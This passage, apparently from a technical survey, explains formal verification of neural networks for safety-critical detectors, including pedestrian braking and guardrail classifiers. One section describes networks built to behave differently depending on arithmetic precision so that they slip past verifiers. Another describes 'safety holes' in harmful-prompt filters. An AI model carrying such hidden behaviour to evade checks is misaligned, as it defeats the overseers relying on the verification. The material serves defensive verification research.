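The proof for *s* = 0.6 is local, whereas the global requirement is that the decision be independent of reflectance for every *s*. This is a two-run property, and the usual way to verify it is to join two copies of the network into one. In our example, both copies receive the same *s*, but one receives *r* and the other *r*′. The verifier then searches for values of *s*, *r* and *r*′ for which the first copy reports a hazard and the second does not. If there are none, the requirement holds.

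With the threshold at 1.1, two cases are enough:

- If *s* is at least 0.2, neither unit's input can be negative. Both copies give a score of 2*s*, so they make the same decision.
- If *s* is below 0.2, the first unit stays below 0.4 and the second below 0.2. Neither copy can reach 1.1, so both report no hazard.

This proves the global requirement. But with the threshold at 0.25, reflectance changes the decision for every *s* that is at least 0.05 and less than 0.125.

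The first case works only because the formulas show that the two scores are equal. A program that calculated a separate range for each copy's score could not complete the proof around *s* = 0.55, where the score is 1.1, because both ranges would contain values above and below the threshold however finely it split the inputs. Two-run proofs therefore need a method that tracks how the copies are related. They also need enough computing power for twice as many units.

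### Why exact verification is hard

Each unit that can be either positive or zero doubles the number of possible cases, so 50 such units give about 10¹⁵. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but every known method for finding one or ruling one out takes exponential time in the worst cases. A method that avoided this exponential growth would also make a large family of other hard problems faster to solve.

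One of these is the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. A network can represent it with 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, the condition "*a* or *b* or not *c*" becomes the unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*), which gives 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. Further units exclude inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always find an input meeting every condition, or prove that none exists, would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

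The organisers of VNN-COMP used this construction to test the verifiers themselves. They included 100 such networks, half built from conditions that can be satisfied and half from conditions that cannot, so they knew the right answers in advance.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If the inputs vary only a little, most units in a typical network stay positive or stay at zero throughout, and the program has to split only the rest into separate cases. As the variation set grows, more units can change, and the problem gets closer to the worst case.

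### What current tools can handle

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which allowed each tool at most six hours in total on each collection of problems. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools now all use much the same approach, linear bound propagation on graphics processors combined with branch and bound.

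The networks varied greatly in size:

| Collection | Parameters in the network | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel up to all 150,528 colour values |
| cGAN, generated images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | the vehicle's distance and four numbers that control the scene |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | camera position or angle, for example by 0.01 mm or 0.00025° |
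| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | every colour value, by up to 1/255 |
| safeNLP, a filter for text | 4,000 | the 30 numbers that represent a sentence |

These are the sizes of the networks entered, whether or not the tools could prove anything about them, so 138 million parameters may not be the current limit. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The cGAN problems have only five varying inputs, which makes splitting practical. The vision transformers are tiny, but they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. To make them verifiable, their designers removed so many layers that the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

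For a hazard detector, the range of variation a proof covers matters as much as the size of the network. A car travelling at 40 km/h with a camera that takes 30 images a second moves about 37 cm between images, which is 37,000 times the 0.01 mm camera movement in MetaRoom. Even a proof for a large network may therefore cover less variation than a detector encounters between two images.

### Brightness and colour

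The first meaningful attributes that researchers could verify over a wide range were changes with an exact formula. In 2019, Semantify-NN split ranges of hue into smaller pieces, but someone had to choose their size. The verifier fails on a piece that is too large, which wastes the time spent on it, while making the pieces too small leaves far too many to check.

In 2022, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, presented VeeP, a program that learns the best size as it goes along. After each attempt, it estimates how the speed of the proof depends on the size δ of the next piece. The speed is the range proved per unit of time, which they found to be roughly proportional to

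δ × e^(−βδ).

This is largest at δ = 1/β. VeeP also estimates how large a piece can be before the verifier fails, and chooses the fastest piece that should still succeed.

To make the test of VeeP demanding, its developers first searched for the smallest change that flipped the network's decision about a photograph, then measured how much of the range up to that change VeeP could prove safe. On their smaller networks, VeeP proved 96% of the range on average, in 29 minutes per photograph. Ordinary branch and bound, which halves a piece of the range whenever it fails to prove that piece safe, proved 74% in 54 minutes.

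The difference was larger for AlexNet, a photograph classifier with 600,000 units. With eight graphics processors and a limit of three hours, VeeP proved 92% of the brightness range in an average of 130 minutes, while branch and bound proved 6%. This comparison used only ten photographs. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also had to replace one type of layer in AlexNet because the underlying verifier did not support it.

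VeeP comes close to finding exactly how much brightness a network can tolerate, but only for one photograph at a time. At 130 minutes each, the 18,000 images from a ten-minute drive would take more than four years. It can also combine only two features. Verifiers have since become faster. In 2025, the developers of α,β-CROWN reported a way to discard parts of the problem already settled, which cut the running time by more than half on a set of control problems.

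### Poses and faces

No simple formula describes how an image changes when a person turns their head, so researchers define such changes through the latent codes of a generative model. The obvious way to verify a network over a set of codes is to feed the generative model's output into the network and treat the two as one. The verifier must then compute bounds through both, and the proof covers only images that the generative model can generate.

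Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, avoided both problems in 2023. They divide the network into early layers, which extract features from the image, and later layers, which make the decision. A reversible layer, trained for the purpose, converts the features into a latent code. The proof then works in four steps:

1. Convert two images, such as a face and the same face flipped, into codes.
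2. Take every code on the straight line between them as the variation set.
3. Run the reversible layer backwards to turn this set into a set of features.
4. Prove that the later layers make the same decision for all of these features.

The generative model is needed only for training and for turning counterexamples into images that people can inspect.

In one experiment, they used a network with 72,000 units that classifies faces by gender, and tried to prove the property for 100 pairs of faces:

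| Method | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small generative model in front of the network | 59 | 41 | 0 | 32.8 s |
| Large generative model in front of the network | 0 | 21 | 79 | none found |
| Reversible layer, 64-number code | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Reversible layer, 392-number code | 96 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 s |

Each method defines the set of faces differently, so the rise from 59 to 95 does not show that the network is more reliable than it had seemed. Part of the gain in speed comes from proving less. With the reversible layer, the early layers only define the set, so the verifier examined between 64 and 648 units. The proof does not show that a new photograph of a half-turned head would produce features inside that set.

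The same method proved the property for 93 to 96 of 100 pairs of rotated and rescaled traffic signs, in two to four seconds each. But when the code could vary in every direction instead of along a line, Hanspal and Lomuscio proved the property for fewer than 10% of the images, even for very small variations.

Counterexamples also need checking. When the codes were converted back into faces, only 34% of the images showed the fault in the complete network. For the rest, a short search starting from the same code found a face that showed it.

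### Credit and reoffending

The proofs so far are local. Athavale and colleagues (2024) proved global requirements by joining two copies of a network and giving the result to Marabou, an existing verifier. They also had to calculate confidence, which Marabou does not support, so they approximated the confidence curve with 35 straight segments. The approximation is accurate for two classes, but with three the confidence can be off by up to 0.17.

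Four small networks, with up to 50 units each, were trained on tables of personal data. One predicts from an applicant's details whether a loan is a good or bad risk. A proof that took about ten seconds showed that changing the applicant's gender never changes this network's decision if its confidence is above 50%. The same result was proved for age. Because there are only two classes, the more likely one always has a confidence of at least 50%. The condition therefore excludes only exact ties, so this is very nearly a proof for all applicants.

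The result is less impressive given the sensitivity requirement. The network classifies 71% of the applicants correctly, but 70% of the applicants in this dataset are good risks, so approving everyone would be almost as accurate. The network doesn't give every applicant the same answer, but a network whose answer rarely changes can easily be invariant.

Another network predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Changing an offender's gender could flip its prediction at every confidence level tested. Changing ethnicity flipped a prediction made with 96.9% confidence, and a proof that took nearly three hours showed that it never flips one made with more than 99.9% confidence. The approximation could not determine whether flips occur between these two values.

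Fifty units is far too few for an image detector. Tables of personal data also have the advantage that gender is a single entry, so it is easy to write down the set of all pairs that differ in it. A 2026 paper on differential zonotopes by the same researchers continues this work on global properties.

### Votes of decision trees

Some hazard detectors use decision trees instead of neural networks to examine a table of measurements. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the measurements, and an ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. The tests divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and the decision is constant within each region.

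Suppose a detector uses three decision trees to screen vehicles for radioactive material, and raises an alarm if at least two vote for one. The first tree votes for an alarm if the radiation count is above 100, and the second if it is above 80. The third does so above 90 for a car, but only above 150 for a truck. These limits divide the counts into five ranges, so the two vehicle types give ten cases. Between 90 and 100, a car gets two votes and triggers the alarm, while a truck gets only one vote and does not. In the other four ranges, the result is the same for both types. Because the ten cases cover every possible count, checking them finds every count at which the vehicle type changes the result.

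Hundreds of trees create too many regions to list, so Gisolfi (2022), in *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, translates the trees and their votes into a satisfiability problem. A solver then looks for an input that breaks the requirement or proves that there is none. He applied this method to more than 100,000 samples from radiation screening at border crossings and checked, among other properties, that different vehicle attributes never reduce the assessed risk. This requirement is one-sided, like those for clothing.

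The thesis also verifies global fairness and lists all the counterexamples, so an engineer can see the pattern of a fault and not just one instance. For medical alarms, it adjusts the voting threshold until the solver can prove a safety constraint, then looks for the threshold with the fewest false alarms. This approach suits a detector that reads a few dozen measurements, but street scenes usually need a neural network.

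### Changes described in words

Two studies from 2026 apply proofs to much larger models by verifying only the last step of the calculation. The first concerns vision-language models, which convert images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify an image, the model compares the image's embedding with those of several descriptions, such as "a photo of a gyoza", and chooses the closest.

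Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, define the attribute with a pair of descriptions, one of the original and one of the changed version. The two descriptions span a plane in the space of embeddings. The program rotates the part of the image's embedding that lies in this plane towards the second description, and leaves the rest unchanged. If φ is the angle, the difference between the scores of any two classes has the form

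*A* cos φ + *B* sin φ + *C*.

The value whose sign determines the decision can change sign at most twice in a full turn, so the program can calculate exactly the angles at which the decision changes. Unlike earlier methods based on generative models, it doesn't need a search or training images of the attribute.

In one example, a photograph of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, keeps its label until the change towards "triangular" is 77% complete, when the label becomes "samosa". A change towards "on a plate" never alters the label. The method calculates where the label changes, but a person still has to decide whether it should. The change to "samosa" may not be a fault, because a sufficiently triangular dumpling does look like a samosa.

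A tester could describe a change from black clothing to reflective workwear in the same way. The proof would be exact for the rotated embeddings, but it would not cover the image encoder, which turns a photograph into an embedding. If the encoder gives a photograph of a road worker an embedding like that of a traffic cone, that embedding may be far from all the rotated ones, and the proof would not reveal the fault.

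### Filters for harmful prompts

Companies use guardrail classifiers to detect harmful requests to a language model. The hazard is the harmful content, and the wording is largely a nuisance attribute, because rephrasing a harmful request does not make it harmless. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues tried to prove that such classifiers flag every request in a harmful region.

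They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran 10,000 toxic texts through them. They recorded the numbers that each classifier produced just before its last layer, and enclosed these in a multidimensional box. The last layer multiplies each number *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score. If *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the limits of the box, the lowest total anywhere inside it is

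Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*.

A single calculation therefore shows whether the classifier flags every point in the box, even for a model with eight billion parameters.

For all three classifiers, every set of boxes contained points that the classifier would pass as harmless. Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes, but they could not turn them back into text, so they could not show that a real request would get through. The formula combines the worst value in every dimension, and perhaps no text produces that combination.

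The boxes also described harmful text poorly. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts held back for testing. They therefore tried a second description, which models the harmful region as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions and calculates how much of it lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, this coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A stricter threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%. These percentages are probabilities that depend on how well the distributions fit, so they don't prove the property for every input.

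The safeNLP problems in VNN-COMP use smaller boxes, which are closer to a variation set. Each box encloses many rewordings of one sentence, and the verifier has to prove that the filter gives the same answer everywhere in the box. This proof also leaves out the language model that turns the sentence into numbers.

### Invariance by construction

All of these methods apply to a finished detector. A developer can also build the detector so that invariance follows from its design, whatever the size of the network.

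The method requires a finite set of edits that is closed, which means that every version of an input leads to the same list of versions. Let *E*(*x*) be this list for the input *x*. The detector calculates the score of each version and uses the highest:

*M*(*x*) = the maximum of *s*(*x*′) over all *x*′ in *E*(*x*).

If *x*′ is a version of *x*, then *E*(*x*′) = *E*(*x*), so the detector compares the same scores for both inputs and finds the same maximum. This proof holds for any network and any threshold.

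Suppose the program that flags emergency messages should treat "father", "neighbour" and "colleague" alike. A message about chest pain scores 0.7 with "father", 0.4 with "neighbour" and 0.6 with "colleague", and the threshold is 0.5. The original program would miss the message about the neighbour. The new one gives all three messages 0.7, the highest of the original scores, so it flags them all.

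The new program can raise more false alarms than the original because it flags a message whenever the original would flag any of its three versions. Suppose the original wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in each version. If the same messages cause the error each time, the rate stays at 1%, but if they are all different, it rises to 3%. The new program misses a real emergency only if all three versions score too low. The developer can raise the threshold to remove some of the false alarms, which preserves the invariance but loses some of the extra detections. The original program also has to run three times for each message.

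Closure is easy to achieve for a list of words or for quarter turns of a luggage scan, which only move the pixels. "Make the image 10% brighter" is not closed, because applying it to the brighter version gives a third, even brighter image. Clothing is harder still, because an editor would have to produce exactly the same set of images whether the person started in black or in workwear, and generative editors are not that precise. The editor would also have to find the person before changing the clothes. If it misses people in reflective strips, it will not create the version in black that the detector would have recognised.

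### Deleting the attribute

Removing the attribute from the input may seem simpler. If a program for screening vehicles never receives the vehicle type, changing the type cannot affect its decision, so the proof is trivial.

However, other entries can reveal the type. Suppose 90% of trucks and 2% of cars weigh more than five tonnes, and the program misses radioactive material in every vehicle above that weight. It will miss the material in 90% of trucks and 2% of cars without receiving the type. Weight is then a proxy for the type. The developer could delete weight as well, but heavy cargo can absorb radiation, so the program may need the weight to interpret a low count.

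An image has no separate entry for clothing. Painting over reflective strips leaves strip-shaped patches that the detector can respond to instead. The glare around the strips and the camera's darker exposure would also remain. Even removing the strips perfectly would leave the helmet and the traffic cones, and a detector that had learned to ignore figures beside traffic cones would still miss the road worker.

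## What a proof leaves open, and how proofs and tests are combined

Suppose a verifier has proved that a pedestrian detector reports a hazard for every image in a set that represents people in different clothes. The manufacturer wants to conclude that its car will brake for a person whatever the person wears. That follows only if five other things are true:

- The set contains the images that the camera would record of people in real clothes.
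- The proof applies to new scenes as well as to those the manufacturer used.
- The car's computer makes the same decisions as the model in the proof.
- The sensors, the tracking software and the brakes turn the decision into a stop in time.
- Nobody changes the software afterwards.

### The embedding gap

A requirement about clothing concerns people, coats and roads, but a verifier works with lists of numbers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the resulting problem the embedding gap. Let *f* be the network, *e* the conversion of a real situation into the network's input, *u* the conversion of its output back into a statement about the world, and *s* the program that uses the result. The full argument then has three steps:

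1. Ξ(*f*): the network has a property Ξ, stated in numbers. Here, the score reaches the threshold for every input in the set.
2. For every network *g*, Ξ(*g*) implies Φ(*u* ∘ *g* ∘ *e*): a network with this property, combined with the two conversions, finds a person in any outfit.
3. For every detector *h*, Φ(*h*) implies Ψ(*s*(*h*)): a car with such a detector brakes in time.

A neural network verifier proves only the first step. The second step is manageable if *e* has a formula. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a specification language in which engineers write a car controller's safety conditions in metres and include the function that converts metres into the network's inputs. The software translates the conditions for a verifier. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how to export the result to a theorem prover,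 a program that checks mathematical arguments, so that engineers can use it in a proof about the whole system.

Nobody has a formula for *e* when the attribute is a pedestrian's clothing, so the manufacturer has to rely on a substitute set, which can contain too much or too little.

Cordeiro and colleagues give a simple example of a set that includes inputs that cannot occur. A program may represent "no" and "yes" as 0 and 1, but verifiers usually allow every number in between, because restricting many inputs to separate values makes the proof take much more computation. A counterexample at 0.97 is then not a real fault, because the program never receives that value.

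The problem is more serious if the set includes cases that need a different answer. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes a program that must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a human. A verified region around such questions may also contain the numbers that represent a sentence asking something else, and the proof then guarantees that the program answers that sentence wrongly. Researchers cannot convert the region back into sentences to check for this. Similarly, a region in which a detector always reports a hazard may contain images of an empty road.

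A set that is too small leaves out real cases, as the box around toxic texts did for the Llama-based filter. For clothing, a tester can measure this by photographing people in real garments and counting how many photographs fall inside the set.

### New scenes

A local proof applies to variations of one recorded scene, but a car constantly meets new scenes. However, if a verifier proves the local property for each of 3,000 scenes drawn at random from the operating domain, we can be 95% confident that the property holds for at least 99.9% of the scenes in that domain. The proof covers every outfit in each variation set, so only the scenes are sampled, whereas a test with matched pairs samples the outfits too.

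Another remedy is to verify larger regions. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance by Grese and Pasareanu published by the University of York, describes a method called DeepSafe. It groups similar inputs that have the same label, then uses a verifier to find how far from each group's centre the network provably still gives that label. Grese and Pasareanu suggest that a system could check during use whether a new input lies in one of these "safe regions". If the network always reports a hazard in that region, clothing cannot make it miss the hazard.

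For images, this method has the familiar problem of measuring distance in pixels. A region large enough to include the same person in two different coats may also include an image of the empty road, in which case the proof should fail.

### The car's arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network's parameters as real numbers and calculate bounds on the exact result. A car's computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of the operations matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Processors often split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, so the order can vary from run to run.

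According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that a property can fail on an actual computer even though a verifier has proved it for the real-number model. They developed a search for inputs that cause such failures.

Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but that does not solve the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such a verifier computes correct bounds on the network's exact output, whereas the car acts on the rounded output. They call a verifier practically sound only if its bounds hold for every output the deployed network could produce. They prove that the usual methods of computing bounds do not guarantee this when the order of operations is unknown.

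They also tested eight verifiers on networks built to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. Each verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four kinds of network. A dishonest supplier could therefore deliver a network that passes verification and then misbehaves in the car. The tests did not measure how often rounding changes an ordinary detector's decision, which is mainly a risk when a score lies very close to the threshold.

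A carmaker has some ways to deal with this because it chooses the hardware. It can fix the order of operations and use a verifier that follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. Szász and colleagues say this would make the limits valid. The carmaker can also use fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known maximum. If it can show that rounding never changes the score by more than 0.001, a proof that the score stays at least 0.001 above the threshold is enough.

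The verified network may also differ from the deployed one simply because of an error in converting between file formats. Verifiers usually read networks in a standard format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues report that developers still do much of the conversion by hand, without proof that the two versions agree. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence with no mathematical definition.

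The verifier can contain errors too, so Marabou can produce a record of its proof for a simpler program to check. Marabou's built-in checker also uses rounded arithmetic, but a separate, slower checker uses exact arithmetic.

### From detection to braking

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published the design and test results of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. One of its requirements is that it must identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance". Several components have to work before the car brakes:

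1. The radar detects an object and calculates that a collision is less than four seconds away.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. An anomaly detector compares the area around the pedestrian with the images used in training, and rejects it if it looks too unfamiliar.
4. A set of rules excludes physically impossible cases, such as flying pedestrians.
5. The brake software sends the command.

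A proof about the network does not rule out a failure in another step. If the radar misses the person, the network never examines the image. Borg and colleagues gave every simulated pedestrian the same radar signature, so their tests could not show whether clothing affects the radar.

The anomaly detector was meant to stop the car from braking for objects such as cones and pyramids, and it rejected all of them. But it also rejected pedestrians. The final test images showed three figures that the developers had not used in training:

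| Figure | Images of the figure | Missed by the network | Missed after the anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The network missed the construction worker least often, but the anomaly check raised his miss rate from 0.08% to 3.8%, probably because none of the three figures in the training images wore workwear. Being male does not explain the increase, because in an earlier set of test images the check added only ten misses for a man in business-casual clothes. But the figures also differ in body shape, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of clothing.

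All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres of the car, where the requirements allowed a miss rate of up to 7%. The rate for all three figures together was 3.2%, and Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met its requirements. If the images at this distance are split evenly among the three figures, the miss rate for the construction worker alone was nearly 9%.

The simulator ran each figure through the same 616 scenarios, so a tester could have compared the results image by image. If the images correspond one to one, the difference between 2,600 and 87 misses means swapping the woman for the construction worker changed the result in at least 2,500 images.

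Tests of the complete system did not reveal this problem. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker, SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity every time. It still hit the pedestrian in two, so correct detection is not enough to prevent a collision. In one of these, a woman started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which had barely slowed when it hit her.

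All these scenarios took place in clear daylight on a rural road without other traffic. A real camera adds further variation. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy differed by 6% when researchers considered the whole image-recognition process, including camera noise and image processing.

### Software updates

Like a clean test record, a proof applies to only one version of the network. But rerunning the verifier takes only computer time, whereas tests with real garments need a track. The manufacturer must also repeat the tests of the other components if the new network interacts with them differently.

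Changes outside the network can also make earlier proofs and test results inapplicable. Cordeiro and colleagues note that machine-learning software may choose a different algorithm for the same operation or merge layers to run faster. An update to that software can therefore change the arithmetic without changing any parameter. A new camera changes the images, and a stricter anomaly check can reject pedestrians whom the old one accepted. To know that its evidence still applies, the manufacturer has to record the version of each component and compare it with the version installed in the car.

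### How far guarantees can reach

Researchers disagree about whether formal guarantees can cover a system's effects on the real world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that they can and that safety-critical AI needs them. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves either that the system meets the specification or that the probability of violating it is below some limit. The world model lets the verifier prove statements about outcomes, such as whether a car hits anyone, as well as about a network's outputs.

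Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone are insufficient because testers can miss serious faults. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. A million safe miles may be weak evidence of an automated car's safety if human drivers later become more aggressive around automated cars.

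AI has been compared with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory. However, engineers can calculate the forces on a bridge from measured loads and known properties of steel, while there is no comparable theory of how people in every kind of clothing will look to a camera.

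The main objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. This is especially serious for perception, because a proof needs a mathematical description of what the camera will record, and only measurements can show whether that description is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a camera takes 30 images a second, each image is one step, and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety after an hour (108,000 steps) is about 90%. A useful guarantee for a car's lifetime would need a far smaller ε, and somebody would have to justify that number with evidence about real roads.

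Second, they argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This may be a good reply for advanced AI, but it does not help with emergency braking, because a detector can miss a road worker without being able to plan anything.

Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit so that other people can check them. But different methods need different assumptions. A track test with a real jacket does not need a model of how the jacket reflects light, as a proof does, but it relies on the assumption that other jackets and roads will give similar results.

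Dalrymple and colleagues accept that hand-built models are practical mainly where engineers know or control the environment, and that even a perfect model of physics would leave many facts to be learned from data. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. At the highest level, the specification has to hold in every possible world, so no model is needed. A camera-based pedestrian detector cannot reach that level, because a person in black on a dark enough road can look the same to the camera as an empty road.

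Later work has supported both sides. Szász and colleagues showed that a guarantee also needs an accurate model of the computer. Cordeiro and colleagues listed five things that a full verification method needs, including ways to handle the embedding gap and the differences between model and implementation. They found no tool that provided all five, and some leading tools provided none. But languages such as the one in *Vehicle* can now connect a proof about a network with a proof about a larger system, at least when the network's inputs have a clear physical meaning.

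### Safety cases

A manufacturer doesn't have to choose between proof and testing. It can combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a method for machine-learning components from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages and calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. For a clothing requirement, the stages would work as follows:

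1. **Scope.** Engineers define the operating domain and the detector's role in preventing collisions.
2. **Requirements.** They turn "brake for people whatever they wear" into measurable requirements for the detector.
3. **Data.** They collect images that cover the relevant garments, and keep some for the final test.
4. **Training.** They train the detector and check it on images set aside for this purpose.
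5. **Verification.** They test it on images that had no influence on its development, or use formal verification.
6. **Deployment.** They install it and check that the complete car meets its safety requirements.

Borg and colleagues used tests at the fifth stage because testing methods were much more mature than formal methods for networks like theirs, which had 7.5 million parameters. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network ran the tests.

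Borg and colleagues combined AMLAS with ISO 21448, a standard for dangers that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector fails to recognise an unusual outfit. Manufacturers who follow the standard reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios and look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Two related documents are ISO/IEC 24029-2, on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles.

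### A safety case for clothing

In a safety case for the clothing requirement, formal proof would support one claim among several:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The list of garments covers what people wear in the operating domain | workwear standards, street recordings, crash reports | rare or new garments |
| The proved set contains the images the camera records of people in these garments | photographs of real garments, each checked against the set | garments, poses and lighting that nobody photographed |
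| The detector reports a hazard throughout the set | formal proof | an error in the verifier |
| The set contains no images of an empty road | searches and tests with empty roads | parts of the set that nobody examined |
| The car's computer makes the same decisions as the verified model | fixed arithmetic, or a proof with a margin for rounding | an undocumented difference in the software |
| A monitor recognises images outside the set, and the car responds safely | tests with garments kept out of development | pedestrians whom the monitor rejects |
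| The car stops in time | track runs with the same dummy in different outfits | untested speeds and paths |
| The installed software is the version that the engineers assessed | a comparison of the files | an unrecorded change |

The proof may give no better an estimate of the miss rate than testing does. Suppose the manufacturer takes 3,000 photographs of randomly chosen people, and all of them fall inside the proved set. At 95% confidence, fewer than 0.1% of such photographs fall outside it, so the detector misses the person in fewer than 0.1% of them. The manufacturer could have claimed the same figure without the proof by running the detector on the same photographs and finding no misses.

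If conditions change, for example because a rare jacket becomes fashionable, the estimate from the photographs may no longer apply, but the proof still covers every image of the jacket that lies inside the set. During a journey, a car also has no way to check whether its detector has just missed somebody, but a monitor can check whether the current image lies inside the set.

Deciding what the car should do with an image outside the set is difficult. SMIRK does not brake for an object that its anomaly detector has rejected, and the rejection is permanent. This is the wrong response to a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothing, because the clothing may be what the network has trouble with. Braking for everything unfamiliar would also be dangerous. Borg and colleagues judged that unnecessary emergency braking can be fatal and that the driver can do almost nothing about it, whereas a driver can still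 brake for a pedestrian the system misses. A better response might be to warn the driver and slow down gently while the radar continues to track the object.

The weakest claim is that the proved set contains the images the camera would record of people in real clothes. Enlarging the set makes this more likely, but also makes the proof harder and raises the risk of including images of an empty road. The evidence for the claim comes only from garments that somebody thought to photograph, and ADAC's results for vests and workwear show how much the choice of garment can matter.
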